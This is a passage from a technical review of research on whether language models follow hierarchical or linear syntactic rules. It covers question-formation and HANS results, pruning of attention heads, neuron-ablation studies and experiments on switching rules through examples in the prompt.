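They suggest that models may favour the plain form of a word over a marked one, such as a negated form, because plain forms are usually more common in text. This preference could easily affect the test results, because the two auxiliaries in the sentences they print are always the same verb with and without "not", as in "have" and "haven't".

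These errors are surprising because the models had learned from enormous amounts of grammatical English. Mueller and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the cause is a poor grasp of syntax, a preference for the wrong rule, or difficulty in learning a task from a prompt. High in-distribution accuracy makes the last explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They also could not rule out that the test sentences were in the models' training data. None of the GPT models reported having seen the dataset when asked, but this is weak evidence, because a model may not be able to report what it was trained on. If the answers were in the training data, the scores probably overstate how well the models generalise.

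### An inference test

Rewriting sentences is an unusual task, so Mueller and colleagues also tried HANS, a test of whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another. The pairs of sentences are designed around three shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "yes":

- **Lexical overlap** means assuming that sentences with the same words support each other. "The actor was paid by the doctor" would then imply "The actor paid the doctor".
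- **Subsequence** means accepting any sentence that appears word for word inside the other. "The actor near the doctor danced" would then imply "The doctor danced".
- **Constituent** means accepting any complete phrase of the other sentence's tree. "If the artist slept, the doctor ran" would then imply "The artist slept".

The correct answer to all three examples is "no". For each shortcut, Mueller and colleagues used 100 pairs with the correct answer "no" and 100 with the correct answer "yes", 600 in total. The eight exemplars came from MNLI, a general collection of inference examples. They were not designed to fit two rules equally well, so this is a less direct test of which rule a model infers from ambiguous examples.

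Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt, then with verbal steps. The column for "yes" pairs is an average over the three shortcuts.

| Model | "Yes" pairs | "No" pairs: lexical overlap | "No" pairs: subsequence | "No" pairs: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 → 99 | 86 → 0 | 76 → 0 | 85 → 6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 → 97 | 99 → 94 | 70 → 48 | 74 → 35 |
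| text-davinci-002 | 72 → 97 | 98 → 84 | 86 → 48 | 88 → 38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 → 100 | 99 → 99 | 50 → 34 | 61 → 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 → 8 | 82 → 5 | 27 → 11 | 9 → 12 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 94 → 92 | 48 → 46 | 49 → 35 |
| PaLM | 98 → 99 | 97 → 94 | 57 → 57 | 27 → 13 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100 | 78 → 96 | 36 → 41 | 3 → 2 |
| Llama 2 | 94 → 98 | 99 → 91 | 78 → 51 | 27 → 11 |
| CodeLlama | 89 → 68 | 96 → 100 | 56 → 89 | 55 → 47 |

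With plain prompts, most models got nearly all the lexical-overlap pairs right, so they were not simply comparing words. They did much worse on the "no" pairs for the other two shortcuts. The subsequence error in the example resembles AGREE-RECENT because it treats the noun nearest the verb as the subject. Even GPT-4 got fewer than half of those pairs right.

Low scores in the constituent column, however, are not evidence of a rule based on word position. A model that concludes that the artist slept may have grouped the words correctly but overlooked the meaning of "if".

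Verbal steps mostly raised accuracy on "yes" pairs and lowered it on "no" pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the steps made the models more prone to the shortcuts. Since all three shortcuts lead to "yes", a general tendency to answer "yes" could produce a similar pattern. That tendency probably explains GPT-3's results. It doesn't explain the results of text-davinci-003, which still got 99% of the lexical-overlap pairs right while its accuracy on constituent pairs fell from 61% to 11%. The verbal steps identify the subject and verb of each sentence, which may draw attention away from words like "if".

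Three models did not fit the pattern. With verbal steps, Flan-PaLM improved from 78% to 96% on lexical-overlap pairs where "no" was right, and its other scores changed little. CodeLlama answered "no" more often with verbal steps, which improved its score on subsequence pairs where "no" was right but lowered it where "yes" was right. GPT-3.5 Turbo got most pairs of both kinds wrong, perhaps because it often did not answer in the expected form.

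Models trained on code had no consistent advantage on HANS. If training on code improved models' handling of syntax in general, it should have helped here too.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the transformation tests on models from 2025 or 2026 with examples chosen to fit both rules. The original comparison may be impossible to repeat exactly, because OpenAI stopped supporting code-davinci-002 during the study and Mueller and colleagues could finish only by using Microsoft's cloud service.

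The closest newer result comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored above 96% on both question formation and tense reinflection when given at least one worked example of each task. They were studying how the model represents structure internally, and they do not say whether the examples in the prompt were ambiguous. An example that fits only the syntactic rule could have shown the model which rule to use.

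The test included disambiguating sentences, such as "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician", for which the correct question starts with "Would", not "Will". The overall score doesn't measure accuracy on these sentences alone, but it limits how many the model could have got wrong. If a quarter of the test sentences were disambiguating, an overall error rate below 4% would mean that the model got more than 84% of the disambiguating ones right.

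Neither "will" nor "would" is negated in that sentence, so MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE does not distinguish between them. Success on such sentences therefore does not show whether newer models still make the error that was most common on questions in 2023.

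## Do the two rules use the same parts of a model?

In small transformers trained on ambiguous questions, the hierarchical and linear rules can coexist, each carried out by a different subset of attention heads. The evidence for large pre-trained models is weaker. Some of their neurons matter more for ordinary sentences than for sentences built by rules that count words, but the test sentences leave it unclear whether those neurons respond to syntax.

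### Pruning a network down to one rule

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each mixing information between words differently. Ahuja and colleagues trained a six-layer network on question formation, with eight heads in each layer, or 48 in total. To find out whether some of these heads could follow a rule on their own, they pruned the network, removing some parts and leaving the rest unchanged.

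They gave each head a gate. An open gate lets the head's output through, and a closed gate replaces it with zero. They then trained only the gates, keeping all the network's weights fixed, to minimise:

loss on the chosen examples + λ × (number of open gates)

The loss is the error in predicting the question's first auxiliary, and λ, set to 0.015, controls how strongly the procedure favours closing gates. Small adjustments can't move a gate with only two positions, so each gate starts as a random value whose distribution can shift gradually, and ends fully open or fully closed. The heads with open gates form a subnetwork.

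Ahuja and colleagues pruned with three different goals. The table shows the results for a network that had trained for 15,000 steps and did not yet generalise hierarchically.

| Goal of the pruning | Generalisation accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Do well on the ambiguous training examples | 23% |
| Do well on 100 disambiguating examples | 100% |
| Do well on the ambiguous examples and badly on disambiguating ones | 0% |

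Pruning on the ambiguous examples alone removed about 80% of the heads without lowering in-distribution accuracy, so the smaller network behaved much like the original. The subnetwork that scored 0% still got every in-distribution question right. Ahuja and colleagues think this subnetwork follows the linear rule. That is the natural reading, but the 0% score doesn't prove it.

Since 48 gates allow about 280 trillion combinations, the pruning might create a rule instead of finding one. To check this, Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights, and the pruning failed for all three goals. This rules out the possibility that the gates alone create the rule. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a random network has learned nothing about auxiliaries.

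### When each subnetwork appears

They repeated the pruning on copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. They first found a subnetwork with the linear pattern of scores at about 6,000 steps, and one that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly at about 9,000 steps, when the full network still scored only 5%. Apart from some early fluctuations, they kept finding both until the end of training, even as the full network moved closer to the hierarchical rule.

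The network already contains heads that can follow the hierarchical rule thousands of steps before the full network starts to follow it. Much of the delay in structural grokking, the late rise in generalisation accuracy, must therefore come from how long these heads take to outweigh the others.

Networks with four or sixteen heads per layer gave the same results. With only one head per layer, pruning usually found neither subnetwork, although these networks averaged about 70% on the generalisation test, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer. Pruning may be too crude to separate the two rules when a network has only six heads, or these networks may work differently. Ahuja and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

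### Adding disambiguating examples to the training data

As a stronger check on the pruning, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous training examples. The full network then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and pruning no longer produced a subnetwork that scored 0% with any of the 128 combinations of settings they tried.

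This network had learned the task, unlike a random one, and had just as many heads to choose from. If pruning could create the linear rule in any network that had learned the task, it should have done so here. The result was similar in the reverse experiment, where no subnetwork reached 100% after training with added examples that fit only the linear rule. Both rules seem to survive in a network only when the training data fits both.

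The added examples made up about 9% of the enlarged dataset. Ahuja and colleagues report only this amount, so the result doesn't show how few examples would be enough.

### Separate subnetworks or a shared core

Ahuja and colleagues allowed their two subnetworks to share attention heads. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied whether subnetworks share parts in BERT. They fine-tuned the model on MNLI and tested it on HANS, an inference test built around shortcuts such as word overlap. They pruned the model twelve times with different random seeds, each time trying to preserve its predictions.

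With half the components removed, all twelve subnetworks stayed within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI. On one type of HANS item, which tests whether "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, almost none generalised to HANS at all.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether it generalised or not, and were already present before the full model began to generalise. Four of them mainly connect words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut requires. Yet removing these heads from the full model sharply lowered its accuracy on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalises by adding further heads that build on the output of the shallow ones. Removing the heads responsible for the shortcut therefore wouldn't make the model more robust.

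This shows that two ways of answering can depend on many of the same parts. It doesn't refute the finding about questions, because BERT was pre-trained, the task was different, and Bhaskar and colleagues pruned to imitate the full model, whereas Ahuja and colleagues searched for subnetworks that behaved differently from it.

### Eighteen small grammars

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) asked whether large pre-trained models use different neurons for the two kinds of rule (*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*). They adapted Musso and colleagues' 2003 experiment on people and tested six open models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

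They wrote three hierarchical and three linear grammars each for English, Italian and Japanese. For every grammar they generated 1,106 pairs of sentences, one following the rule and one breaking it. These are the English grammars:

| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: active sentence | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Hierarchical: subordinate clause | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | … the woman reads chapter the |
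| Hierarchical: passive sentence | a chapter is read by a woman | … is read by woman a |
| Linear: "doesn't" as the fifth word | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Linear: reversed word order | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |
| Linear: question word before the last word | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? |

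Each prompt contained an instruction, ten sentences labelled "Yes" or "No" (five of each), and a new sentence to label. A model's answer was whichever label it gave the higher probability. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran every test four times with different labelled sentences. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models and the three grammars of each kind. Guessing would score 50%. The last row is for English grammars with made-up words.

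| Vocabulary | Hierarchical grammars | Linear grammars |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 63% |
| Italian | 76% | 58% |
| Japanese | 76% | 70% |
| Made-up words | 66% | 57% |

The difference was statistically significant in English and Italian but not in Japanese. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, scored 99% on two of the three linear Japanese grammars, so ten demonstrations can be enough for a model to learn some position-based rules.

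### Finding the neurons that matter

To find the neurons behind these answers, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated what would happen if one neuron behaved as though the model had read a different sentence. A neuron here is a single number in the output of an attention or feed-forward layer. Let t be the test sentence and t′ its partner with the opposite label, and let m be the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The indirect effect of neuron z is:

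IE = m(t, with z set to its value on t′) − m(t)

A large positive effect means that changing this one value pushes the model towards the wrong label, so the neuron was helping it to give the right one. Measuring this exactly, which researchers call activation patching, requires a separate run of the model for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates it instead:

ÎE = (∂m/∂z, measured on t) × (z on t′ − z on t)

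The first factor is the slope, which is how fast m changes with small changes in the neuron's value. The second is the difference in that value between the two sentences. If m rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the neuron's value, and the value is 2 on "a woman reads a chapter" and 5 on "a woman reads chapter a", the estimated effect is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. The estimate treats the slope as constant over the whole change, which is only approximately true, but two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimates for all neurons.

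Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for each grammar. Pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than pairs of one hierarchical and one linear grammar. Linear grammars shared few with each other, except when they used the same rule, such as reversing the words, in different languages. There is therefore no sign of a general "linear" region in the models, which is unsurprising because reversing a sentence and inserting a word in fifth place are quite different operations.

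### Switching the neurons off

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then ablated selected neurons, replacing each one's activity with its average value so that it no longer carried information about the particular sentence. They did this to the neurons for hierarchical grammars, to an equal number of those for linear grammars, and to random neurons.

On hierarchical grammars, removing the "hierarchical" neurons did significantly more damage than removing the "linear" ones in all three languages. On linear grammars, the effects of removing the two sets did not differ significantly in any language. In English, removing either set did more damage than removing random neurons, so the models also used the "hierarchical" neurons to judge sentences from linear grammars.

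The title's claim that the mechanisms are disjoint is too strong. On linear grammars, the models were already so close to guessing that their accuracy had little room to fall, so the experiment may have been unable to show a difference. The selection of "linear" neurons was also incomplete, because there were about twice as many of them as "hierarchical" ones and the researchers dropped the weaker half to make the sets equal. Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model showed no clear selectivity for either kind of grammar.

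### What the last word gives away

A more serious problem is that a model can label the "hierarchical" sentences without using any hierarchy. All the ungrammatical ones come from swapping the last two words, so in English they end in "a" or "the". A model could get every item right by answering "No" whenever the last word is an article. It could also rely on word pairs such as "chapter a" being unlikely, as the bigram model did with children's questions.

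The English linear grammars have the same weakness, since the last word also identifies their ungrammatical sentences. But that word differs between the grammars. It is "doesn't" in one, a question word in another and an ordinary noun in the third. This could explain the pattern of overlap without reference to syntax. The three hierarchical grammars would share neurons because one cue works for all of them, and the linear grammars would share few because each has a different cue.

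The two kinds of grammar also differ in how familiar their sentences are. Each line of the prompt includes the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" In the hierarchical grammars, the answer is "Yes" for normal English, but in the linear ones it is "Yes" for sentences like "chapter a reads woman a". Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the question's wording may make models attend to valid language in general, and that linear grammars could be harder simply because such sentences are so improbable.

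One grammar does put a syntactic rule in conflict with a positional one. In Italian, the article before a noun normally agrees with that noun in gender, as in "una donna legge un capitolo" (a woman reads a chapter). In the linear grammar, the first article agrees with the last noun instead, so "una donna" becomes "un donna" because "capitolo" is masculine, and the correct Italian sentence has the label "No". The six models averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

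### Sentences with made-up words

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs in the English grammars with made-up words to test whether the "hierarchical" neurons merely respond to familiar text. A correct sentence became "a wug ungos the snorfle" and an incorrect one "a wug ungos snorfle the".

The neurons for the hierarchical English grammars overlapped strongly with those for the made-up versions. Removing the hierarchical English neurons reduced accuracy on hierarchical made-up sentences significantly more than removing the "linear" English neurons did. On linear made-up sentences, the effects of removing the two sets again did not differ significantly.

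These results are good evidence that the neurons don't depend on the meanings of particular nouns and verbs. They don't resolve the objection about word order, because the made-up sentences keep "a" and "the" and the incorrect ones still end in an article. A model that had learned only that English sentences don't end in an article would do equally well on both versions.

A better test would use sentences in which a model relying on nearby words would choose the wrong verb form. Agreement across an attractor is one example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet", the attractor, is closer.

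### Agreement in pre-trained models

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how Pythia models, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, choose between singular and plural verbs in such sentences. They compared pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which differ only in the number of the subject. For each pair, they measured the log ratio of the probability of the verb that fits the original subject to that of the verb that doesn't. In the model with a billion weights, this averaged 3.48, and it became −3.48 when the subject switched between singular and plural.

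They found that 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of this effect. Ten of the neurons, at the subject, mark it as plural. The head copies that information to the place where the model predicts the verb, and eight more neurons there influence the choice of form, some of them against agreement. Two interventions tested the circuit:

- Setting these parts to their average activity reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, removing 78% of it.
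- Giving them the activity they have when the subject has the opposite number moved the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to −3.48.

The circuit worked about as well on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, so its effect isn't tied to one sentence pattern. It's less clear how the head picks out the subject, because the first-noun rule would pick it out just as well in the sentences Yao and colleagues used to find the circuit.

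*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The network was over 99% accurate with zero to three attractors. In three of four copies, blocking the verb position's attention to the subject in the second layer cut accuracy to about 50%. The fourth copy failed when the block covered both layers.

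Researchers have also tested whether agreement shares parts of a model with other grammatical tasks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 English phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they located the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Switching these units off lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, though the average effect ranged from under 1 point in one model to 21 in another. Different kinds of agreement, such as "she likes herself" and "these books", shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a single region for hierarchical syntax.

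Counting shared parts can mislead, however, because it treats every connection as equally important. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that subject-verb agreement needs only 0.71% of the connections between components, averaged over five models. These connections, which form the task's circuit, overlapped little with those for other language tasks, such as forming plurals. Yet the circuit for one language task could usually perform another language task better than a reasoning or factual one. The same caution applies to the overlaps between the eighteen small grammars.

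Some of the agreement research does not test which rule a model uses. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied 29 languages and found that models partly reuse the same attention heads to conjugate verbs across languages with overt agreement. But their prompts put a pronoun directly before the verb, so the subject was also the nearest noun or pronoun.

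### Traces of the linear rule

Pre-trained models seem to pass through a stage of making the verb agree with the nearest noun. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed small Pythia models through training and scored each type of sentence separately. At first the models preferred whichever form of the verb was more common, such as "is" over "are". Then accuracy rose where the nearest noun matched the subject in number and fell in some of the cases where it didn't. Accuracy improved for every type only after that.

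Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how often single words occur, then word pairs, then longer sequences. If so, the middle stage would come from word pairs such as "cabinet is" and need not involve a general rule about nouns.

The circuit also keeps changing after the model appears to have learned agreement. Yao and colleagues found that the billion-weight model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, initially using two attention heads, but that a different head later became the main contributor. One of the original two still contributed, but less. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95% by the end of training, and the remaining errors occurred when the nearest noun differed from the subject in number.

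Something in the model may still carry the number of the nearest noun, which would explain these errors, but the errors don't prove it. Yao and colleagues changed only the subject's number, so their method was not suited to finding parts that carry the attractor's number. The early and late heads both carry information about the subject, so they are not a linear and a hierarchical subnetwork.

### Which rule controls the output

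If a network can contain both rules, its generalisation accuracy shows which rule dominates its output but not whether it has also learned the other. The network that scored 5% at 9,000 steps already contained heads that could score 100%, and later networks that mostly followed the hierarchical rule still contained heads that could score 0%. A middling score could likewise come from competition between the two rules, which fits Qin and colleagues' account of training runs that never stabilise.

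Changing which rule a model follows may therefore require much less than teaching it a new one. Ahuja and colleagues raised a model's score from 30% to 100% without changing any weights, using 100 disambiguating examples only to choose which heads to keep. Examples in a prompt can't remove heads, but they change the heads' inputs, so they might also shift the model from one rule to the other.

The coexistence of the two rules in large pre-trained models remains a hypothesis. Ordinary text contains disambiguating sentences, and the small networks had no detectable linear subnetwork when their training data included such examples. But these examples made up 9% of that data, and sentences with attractors are probably much rarer in ordinary text. One could test the hypothesis by pruning a pre-trained model on sentences in which the noun nearest the verb is not the subject, to look for heads that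 follow AGREE-RECENT.

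## Can examples in the prompt make a model switch rules?

Examples in a prompt can make a model drop a preferred rule on a range of tasks, but some strong preferences barely change even when half of the examples contradict them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the number of syntactic examples in a prompt that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one, and Mueller and colleagues' transformation prompts contained only examples that fit both rules. Whether a prompt can switch a model between the two rules must therefore be inferred from other tasks and from studies of how earlier sentences shift grammatical preferences.

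### Why ambiguous exemplars can't test this

The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a measurement of any model. Suppose a model considers only AGREE-RECENT and AGREE-SUBJECT, and starts out favouring AGREE-RECENT by 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each exemplar changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(output | AGREE-SUBJECT) / P(output | AGREE-RECENT)

These are the odds of AGREE-SUBJECT against AGREE-RECENT, so they start at 1/9. To allow for mistakes in the examples, suppose that each rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to the verb form it predicts and 0.1 to the other form.

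If an exemplar turns "My zebra by the yak swam" into "My zebra by the yak swims", "swims" has a probability of 0.9 under both rules. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1/9 even after 800 such exemplars. With "yaks" instead of "yak", "swims" still has a probability of 0.9 under AGREE-SUBJECT but only 0.1 under AGREE-RECENT, so the ratio is 9.

| Disambiguating exemplars | AGREE-SUBJECT : AGREE-RECENT | Probability of AGREE-SUBJECT |
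|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 81 : 1 | 99% |

Ambiguous exemplars help to identify the task because they make both rules more likely than alternatives such as copying the sentence unchanged. But a model that follows AGREE-RECENT after eight ambiguous exemplars might need one disambiguating exemplar or a hundred to switch rules.

GPT-4 behaved much like this on Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes/no values into a single yes/no answer. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that the model used the simpler of two functions when both fitted the examples, and the more complex one when only it fitted. Every example in the second kind of prompt contradicted the simpler function, so the experiment doesn't show how few such examples would have been enough to make the model switch.

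### What real models may do differently

The calculation gives both rules some probability from the start, and no amount of evidence can raise odds of zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) make a similar assumption in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, their theory of in-context learning. Their ideal learner has a fixed set of tasks from pre-training and uses the exemplars to work out which one applies. They prove that, under certain conditions, exemplars eventually outweigh an unfamiliar instruction, because the instruction adds a fixed penalty while the evidence keeps growing. Once the number of exemplars N is large enough, the ideal learner's error is at most βe^(−αN), where α depends on the competing task hardest to tell apart from the right one. The proof requires that the exemplars distinguish the tasks and that the right task has some probability after pre-training.

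The calculation also includes only two rules. When the negated auxiliary is in the relative clause, the correct question contradicts MOVE-FIRST but still fits MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE, which fronts the auxiliary that isn't negated. A prompt could therefore contain many examples that distinguish MOVE-MAIN from MOVE-FIRST without ruling out MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE, the shortcut behind most of the question errors that Mueller and colleagues saw.

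A real model may also keep several rules active at once. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), three examples in the prompt used one arithmetic operation and a fourth used another. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity detected both operations at above-baseline levels.

Finally, the calculation gives every exemplar the same weight, wherever it comes in the prompt. But the order can change a model's answers, so Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) shuffled their exemplars at random in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*.

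### When two features fit the same exemplars

Si and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with extra training in following instructions. Each prompt had 16 texts labelled 0 or 1, and two features of the texts fitted the labels equally well. For example, the texts labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for the opinion or the topic. The researchers then tested the models on texts where the two features gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

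When one of the features was sentiment (whether a review was positive or negative), GPT-3 followed it 89% of the time and text-davinci-002 97%. On inference and question answering, GPT-3 tended to follow surface features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to follow the feature the dataset was designed to test. When classifying toxic comments, neither model followed one feature clearly more often than the other.

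Si and colleagues then made four changes to the prompts, one at a time:

- **Label words:** they replaced 0 and 1 with words that hinted at the intended feature, such as "short" and "long".
- **Instruction:** they described the intended feature at the start of the prompt.
- **Explanations:** they added a sentence to each exemplar that gave the reason for its label, much as in chain-of-thought prompting.
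- **Disambiguating exemplars:** they replaced half of the exemplars with ones that fitted only the intended feature.

The table shows by how many percentage points each change raised the use of the intended feature. The "main" feature is the one the dataset was built for, such as toxicity. The averages for main features exclude sentiment, which the models already preferred.

| Change | GPT-3, to main feature | text-davinci-002, to main feature | GPT-3, to other feature | text-davinci-002, to other feature |
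|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating exemplars | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on GPT-3 but worked well for the instruction-trained model. Disambiguating exemplars helped in every column, though they were not always the most effective change.

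These averages hide large differences between features. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 used another feature instead of sentiment.

| Feature competing with sentiment | Ambiguous exemplars only | Half disambiguating | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
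| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

Eight disambiguating exemplars made the model switch almost completely from sentiment to topic, but had hardly any effect when the intended feature was punctuation. For a rough comparison with the Bayesian illustration, one can treat the shares of answers as odds. The odds against punctuation began at about 110 to 1. If each exemplar had changed them by a factor of 9, three would have put them in favour of punctuation. In fact, eight exemplars only reduced them to 49 to 1.

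The strength of the starting preference doesn't fully explain the resistance. Use of length and capital letters began almost as low as use of punctuation but rose much further. A model may have trouble detecting that punctuation could be relevant. If so, an exemplar that looks decisive to a person gives the model little evidence. The same could be true of MOVE-FIRST or AGREE-RECENT, and tests with ambiguous exemplars wouldn't reveal it.

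The nearest comparison to the syntactic case is between entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and lexical overlap (whether the two share their words). Disambiguating exemplars raised text-davinci-002's use of entailment from 60.8% to 73.1% when they favoured entailment, and its use of overlap from 39.2% to 51.9% when they favoured overlap. They worked better than any other change in both directions, but the gains were modest given that half of the exemplars in these prompts showed which rule to use.

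### Flipped labels

Other experiments give a model examples with reversed labels, so that every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this for six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers by the normal labels, so a score well below 50% means the model has adopted the reversed ones.

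text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so 32 exemplars were enough to reverse most of its answers. The largest version of Google's PaLM fell to 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which means that they stopped relying on the usual meaning of the labels without adopting the new one. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge appears only in large models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same effect of size in other model families, and adds that larger models are also more easily misled by incorrect labels.

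text-davinci-002 is also the model that hardly responded to exemplars favouring punctuation. The two kinds of test make different demands. With reversed labels, a model can go on judging sentiment and just swap its answers, whereas Si and colleagues wanted it to base its answers on something else. Switching from AGREE-RECENT to AGREE-SUBJECT is more like the second case, because the model has to use a different noun. Success with flipped labels is therefore weaker evidence about syntactic rules than it may seem.

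Training after pre-training also affects how readily a model gives up a preference. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of PaLM, never fell below chance when labels were reversed. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a way to undo this effect by further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. These models were much better at following reversed labels, although their extra training had included none.

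Adding more examples doesn't always make a model switch rules completely. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but their predictions stopped improving. Even with as many examples as the prompt could hold, they remained less certain than with normal labels. They learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, which would make sense if part of the difficulty is overcoming an existing preference.

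Small models still failed in more recent work. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they gave the flipped label for 51.6% of reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about the same as guessing.

### Dozens or hundreds of exemplars

Prompts can now hold dozens or hundreds of examples, an approach called many-shot prompting. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) included a flipped-label task based on sentences from financial news. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) used a version of this task along with questions about personality. The examples in the personality prompts gave answers that a narcissist or a psychopath might give, which chat models normally avoid. The paper's main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and up to 128 examples.

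The model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

log odds of the new behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of exemplars, b is the model's starting preference (negative if it disfavours the new behaviour), and γ is the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, every exemplar counts equally, as in the earlier illustration. If α is between 0 and 1, each exemplar adds less than the one before. The odds become even when:

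N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the starting odds are 729 to 1 against a rule and the first exemplar improves them by a factor of 9. Since 729 = 9 × 9 × 9, −b/γ is 3, and three equally weighted exemplars would make the odds even. With α = 0.5, it takes 3², or nine, exemplars. A preference that ten equally weighted exemplars could cancel would take 100. Strong preferences can therefore need far more exemplars than equal weighting suggests, and a short prompt might show no change even though more exemplars of the same kind would eventually make the model switch.

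The fitted curves had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out data, and the formula also predicted the switching points well. However, Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so their results show how a switch happens but not how often a prompt can produce one.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula and lets a hypothesis's starting odds depend on its complexity. If a similar relation held for grammar, the number of examples needed to teach a rule would depend partly on how simply the model can represent that rule.

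A model needs more examples of a rule when earlier examples in the prompt follow a different one. In *When Context Sticks* (2026), models predicted the values of mathematical functions from examples. With more than two examples of a quadratic function and nothing before them, the error was almost always zero. Examples of a linear function at the start of the prompt raised the error, and further quadratic examples lowered it again. Models trained on one type of function after another recovered faster than those trained on a random mixture. Ambiguous syntactic examples should interfere less than the linear functions did, because they fit both rules.

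Stating a rule can work much better than demonstrating it. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules, using up to 512 examples. Scores rose with more examples, though the smallest models learned nothing from them. But with 512 examples, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights scored at least 30 percentage points below the 81.7% it reached when told the rule and given no examples.

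### How earlier sentences shift grammatical preferences

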